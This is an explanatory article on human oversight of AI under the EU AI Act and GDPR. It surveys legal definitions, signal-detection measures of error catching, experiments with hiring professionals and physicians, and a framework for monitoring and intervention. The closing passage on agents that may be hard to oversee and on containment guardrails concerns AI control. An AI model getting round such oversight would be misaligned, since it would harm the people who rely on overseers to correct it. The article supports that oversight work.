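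Suppose the system at Unica's university drafts rejection letters. If no letter goes out until Unica clicks "approve", she is in the loop. If the letters go out at midnight unless she stops them, she is on the loop. The two arrangements may look similar on her screen, but if she is ill, no letters go out in the first case, while in the second they still do.

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of corrective involvement by when the correction happens:

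- **Synchronous:** she can intervene before a decision takes effect, as Unica can before midnight.
- **Asynchronous:** she reviews past decisions, perhaps once a week, and can change only how the system handles later cases.
- **Anticipatory:** she sets limits in advance and revises them in the light of how the system behaves. A driver cannot veto emergency braking, because it happens too fast, but she may be able to adjust how sensitive it is.

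The anticipatory mode could be useful for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to check each step. Baum and Laux link it to *The principal's principles* (2026) by Baum, Bergs and colleagues, who include six of the 2024 paper's seven authors. That work concerns indirect oversight, in which a person fits an AI system to her expectations and needs a way to check what it has "understood" of them. Setting limits in advance would probably not be enough to satisfy Article 14, since points (a) and (e) describe someone who monitors the system in operation and can stop it.

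Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. This role is always corrective, so having to approve every decision does not by itself make someone an overseer. Her approval is one of the steps that produce the decision, and she may give it without looking at the case. Even if she looks carefully, she is helping to run the process that an overseer should be able to check from outside.

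The 2026 definition of oversight includes part of what the 2024 account treated as effectiveness. If Mara's stop button is broken, she is an ineffective overseer under the 2024 account. Under the 2026 definition, she may not be an overseer, because she is not in a position to intervene.

One person can hold both roles, sometimes because nobody else is available. Baum and Laux warn that this can lead to conflicts of interest and automation bias. They suggest that someone more independent should review the overall pattern of decisions, or that software should show where the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. People outside the process can also lose their independence. For example, a clinician who has long overseen an early-warning system in intensive care may come to assess risks the way the system does and overlook the ones it fails to detect.

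The distinction is harder to apply to systems that only make recommendations. Herbert is in the loop of the hiring decision because nobody is hired without him. But the system produces its ranking whether or not he acts, and he can disregard it, so he seems to be on the loop of the ranking. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the answer depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. This matters for the law because point (b) specifically mentions systems that advise human decision-makers, and the decision-maker will often be the obvious overseer. Baum and Laux do not present their taxonomy as an interpretation of the Act's terms.

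### Oversight and the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Baum and Laux argue that, as worded, this right depends only on whether a human took part in the decision, so a rubber stamp might be enough to avoid it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the human oversight to be effective. A well-prepared overseer on the loop may therefore protect people better than an inattentive one in the loop.

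Article 22 can demand more than its wording suggests. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying when the score decisively shapes the lender's decision, even if a person at the lender has real power to decide otherwise. The Dutch regulator's guidance of July 2025 requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

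As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, complying with Articles 14 and 26(2) therefore does not ensure compliance with the GDPR. If the rejection letters go out at midnight by default, every rejection Unica leaves unchanged still looks like a solely automated decision, however well she oversees the system. The university might need one of Article 22's exceptions, or a person in the loop who decides on each rejection, in addition to an overseer like Unica.

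### Use by the European Data Protection Supervisor

EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of AI, adopts the 2024 paper's definition of human oversight in its TechDispatch. It also restates the paper's four conditions but calls them "necessary", while Sterz and colleagues make the stronger claim that they are necessary and jointly sufficient. The weaker claim fits EDPS's use of "effective" for oversight that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, because the four conditions cannot guarantee such an impact.

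The EDPS also replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override the system when appropriate. This is close to causal power and doesn't cover inattentive overseers. The EDPS discusses inattention elsewhere, with the example of the safety driver of an Uber test car who was watching television on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

The EDPS retains fitting intentions as a condition and uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example. From 2016 to 2019, this automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. The EDPS holds that staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but management had given them the wrong priorities.

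The TechDispatch contains no legal interpretation. Its follow-up, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions rather than a test of compliance. The checklist includes workload limits, planted errors and a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions. No item directly covers an overseer's intentions, though training in ethical decision-making and authority to halt the system without fear of reprisal, which are both on the list, could support them.

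### The 2026 amendment and the missing standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the application of Articles 14 and 26 but left their wording unchanged. They will apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

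The rules do not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date, or to new copies of the same model, unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring system launched in November 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment also narrows where Article 14 applies directly. The Commission can limit how far the article applies to some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Machinery, which includes the factory robots of the 2024 paper, moves out of the Act's main rules, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The general duty to train staff in using AI is also weaker, because providers and deployers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI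 literacy". Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on human oversight and other requirements by 30 April 2025. The amendment sets no new deadline for them and says only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time". The Commission already had to issue guidelines on Article 14, and the amendment now also requires them for Article 26.

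## How can anyone tell whether oversight works?

Lawmakers made human oversight a central safeguard without much evidence that people can do it well. Ben Green set out this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. As a result, the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let the agency that bought it blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification.

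Research on public attitudes supports Green's worry about false security. According to In-Mind's plain-language article *Human oversight of AI*, many studies find that people are more comfortable with AI when a human takes part, but evidence that the human reduces risk is still limited. The article calls the way the AI Act mandates oversight "at best, empirically naïve". The EDPS also warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. This evidence doesn't rule out effective oversight, and the In-Mind article mentions promising examples, but anyone who relies on an overseer should be able to show that the overseer catches errors.

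### Measuring how well overseers detect errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight can be effective only if people reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. To assess detection, they propose signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can distinguish outputs with errors from those without and how readily they report an error.

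An overseer who either flags or accepts each output can get four results. She scores a hit when she flags a wrong output and a miss when she accepts one. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting one is a "correct rejection", because she rightly rejects the suspicion of an error. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that she flags. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for sensitivity, d′, and response bias, c:

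d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The formulas assume that the evidence of error is normally distributed, with the same spread for wrong and sound outputs. If d′ is zero, the overseer flags sound outputs as often as wrong ones. The value of c is positive when she needs strong evidence before she flags anything and negative when she flags readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check recommendations, describes d′ as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and c as where the overseer sets the threshold between them.

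Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. The first overseer in the table has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.2. The second has the same sensitivity but is more reluctant to flag outputs, with a c of about 1.0, so her false alarm rate is 0.02 and her hit rate is about 0.53. The third approves everything without looking.

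| Overseer | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound outputs flagged | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags more readily (F = 0.10) | 40 | 10 | 95 | 89.5% |
| Flags less readily (F = 0.02) | 26 | 24 | 19 | 95.7% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. Because most outputs are sound, the person who does nothing is right more often than the one who catches 40 errors. The theory also doesn't establish which of the first two overseers is better. The first catches about 14 more errors but raises 76 more false alarms, or between five and six for each extra error caught. That trade-off is worthwhile if a miss means an untreated haemorrhage and a false alarm means a second look at a scan, but it may not be if every false alarm stops a production line.

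A deployer who wants more hits without more false alarms has to raise the overseer's sensitivity. With a d′ of 3.0, the second overseer would catch about 41 errors and still flag only 19 sound outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point to features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity or response bias. The right remedy depends on which of the two needs to change. A warning about automation bias, for example, might make an overseer flag more outputs without helping her see which ones are wrong.

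Benk and Miller found that an AI system can shift people's response bias while their accuracy stays the same. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. One group worked alone, one could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation, and three received recommendations in different forms. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed.

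The participants in this experiment were laypeople solving word puzzles, and a hit meant correctly detecting a theme, not an AI error. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many errors a trained overseer would catch, but it is a reason for evaluators to report sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) separately.

### Why unfairness is harder to detect

Counting hits and misses requires knowing which outputs were wrong. For a heart murmur or a tumour, a later diagnosis can often show this. For fairness, Langer, Baum and Schlicker stress that someone first has to choose a standard. Common standards can't all be met at once. If Unica flags a score because it violates one definition of fairness, the flag is a hit under that definition but may be a false alarm under another. Her d′ therefore changes with the definition, even when her decisions stay the same.

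The AI Act leaves open who chooses the standard of fairness used to judge an overseer's decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether a provider's interpretation of fairness would bind the deployer's overseer. If it does not, the standard can vary between workplaces, and so can the number of decisions counted as mistakes.

Unfairness towards a group is also hard to see in a single case. In the hiring example from the AI Act discussion, a system selected four of ten men and three of ten women. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so chance could easily explain the gap. The same rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be very hard to explain by chance, but an overseer who looks at one application at a time never sees the rates. She needs figures for the whole group, or a colleague who has them. The fairness monitor of Biewer and colleagues checks individual scores, so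 it does not provide such figures.

### Fairness in hiring and lending

The hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals prevent discrimination when an AI system advises them. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for work performance. They also received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much to return, which stood for repaying a loan.

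The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced their accuracy to about 85%, compared with 91% to 92% for the generic models.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see a fair model's grades and 477 to see a generic model's. The grades came with a breakdown by characteristic. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate and that the fair model avoided this. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

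The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, but the two models affected their choices differently. Those who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

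Yet the professionals often went against the software's advice. Even when a model graded the first applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore speak of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals' resistance to the advice did not remove the discrimination.

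This points to a problem with fitting intentions. The professionals could override every recommendation, and they knew that the generic model took gender and nationality into account, but they had no reason to put fairness first. Nobody had appointed them to prevent discrimination, and the pay scheme rewarded them for picking good performers.

The most direct evidence that professionals put their company's interests before fairness comes from follow-up interviews and workshops, where participants saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. But only 13 volunteers took part, too few to show how common this attitude is. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, so a lack of knowledge may explain some of the failure. In addition, all 1,411 professionals were making the decisions themselves, which is a different job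 from checking a process from outside.

The experiment also shows a limit of counting hits and misses. Following an unfair recommendation counts as a miss whether or not the professional noticed it was unfair. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to ask professionals what they noticed as well as record what they did.

### Physicians and a failing system

Langer's group has since tested overseers on a task with known answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants received recommendations from what appeared to be an AI system, which the researchers had edited by hand. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it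 was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the physicians saw the recommendation before making a judgment. The other half had to make their own judgment first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people notice and override wrong advice.

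It did not. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others. Their initial judgments did not become significantly worse over the four blocks, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. They also lost confidence in their own judgment. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

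After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

A malfunction in a hospital might be slower or subtler, and the physicians in the study had no patient in front of them. In the last block, the researchers had mismatched the sound and picture of each recording as an extra warning sign, so the final drop can't be attributed to the wrong advice alone. But the earlier blocks already show that whether oversight "worked" depends on the comparison. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the human alone. In the first block, physicians with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI alone but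 worse than physicians working without it. A hospital could present those later blocks as a success if it reported only the comparison with the AI alone.

### Checklists and tests

Companies and regulators will need a cheaper way to judge oversight than running a new experiment for every system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while the tester records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

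Checklists are quick and familiar from product safety, but an overseer can satisfy every item and still miss most errors. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment, for example, had been told about the AI's training data and accuracy, and could reject any recommendation. Adding more items does not solve the problem, because there is always another possible requirement for skills, shift lengths or working conditions.

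Tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need time, money and people who know how to run studies. The results may not carry over from credit scoring to driverless vehicles, or even from one version of a system to the next. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. People who rely on AI also get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a dilemma. An overseer who passes this year may therefore fail later, which is a reason to repeat the tests even if the system stays the same.

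Testing how well an overseer catches errors takes a lot of time. If she catches 40 of 50 errors, her measured hit rate is 0.80, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.89. If 5% of outputs are wrong, she has to review about 1,000 outputs to see 50 errors. A tester can plant extra errors to save time, but an overseer who sees errors constantly may become more suspicious than she would be at work.

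Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money but miss arrangements that clearly pass the checklist and fail in practice. Regular spot checks with planted errors, which the EDPS checklist already includes, could catch some of these.

They warn that without concrete standards, companies can't be sure whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass. An employer could argue afterwards that its approach had been the best one possible. Small firms without a compliance department might put off using AI altogether. Fairness remains a problem for both methods, because a test needs right answers and a checklist needs clear items.

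### The Dagstuhl framework

From 29 June to 4 July 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met to work on these problems at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Langer was one of the five organisers, and six of the seven people who wrote the 2024 paper attended. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe a general framework as the seminar's main outcome in their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Gaube and colleagues published that framework in 2026.

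They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often shared by several people, in which overseers monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. The framework measures effectiveness by the reduction in harm, which oversight can achieve in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the overseer finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the overseer corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones unchanged, so that human and AI together do better than either would alone. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment achieved some error detection but no synergy.

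The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In a hospital, the task layer might consist of software that marks possible bleeding in head scans, the radiologists who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer might consist of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance, and the tools and procedures they use. One person can have a role in both layers.

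Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of work:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A designer might notice that a model is getting worse and retrain it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might order retraining because of patients' reports.

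This division makes group unfairness a matter for systemic oversight. The person who reviews one application at a time can't see it, but someone responsible for systemic oversight can compare selection rates between groups over weeks or months.

For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information has to be available, and overseers have to notice it and interpret it correctly. Mara may have a clear picture of the flood but overlook it among the feeds from her twelve taxis or mistake it for wet road. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having authority, skill, willingness and coordination with others, and a suitable action must be feasible in the time available without unacceptable drawbacks. Gaube and colleagues link monitoring to epistemic access and intervention to causal power. They cover fitting intentions mainly under "willingness", though the hiring and lending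 experiment might justify giving intentions more attention.

They also turned the framework into a template. Its users describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation. Then, for each kind of oversight, they describe who monitors what, how the overseers assess risks and make decisions, and how they can intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed the risk that two overseers would rely on each other. By stating who has to act and when, an employer could fix this before it harmed anyone.

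The four applications showed that people could fill in the template and that doing so made them notice gaps, but this is not evidence of reduced harm. The applications did not compare harm with and without the resulting oversight arrangements, so the arrangements' effectiveness, as the framework defines it, is unknown. The seminar's working group on evaluation proposed such a comparison, using the performance of AI systems with and without oversight. It also suggested measuring the overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload, the time they take to resolve problems, and the costs to the organisation.

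That comparison is possible only if somebody can oversee the system while it runs. Gaube and colleagues, whose paper concentrates on such real-time oversight, suggest that it may be infeasible when several AI agents interact, because the agents can together produce behaviour that is hard to interpret. These systems might also need containment, meaning guardrails set before deployment to limit what the agents can do. An evaluator would then have to test whether the guardrails hold, since an overseer's hits and misses would cover little of what the agents do.
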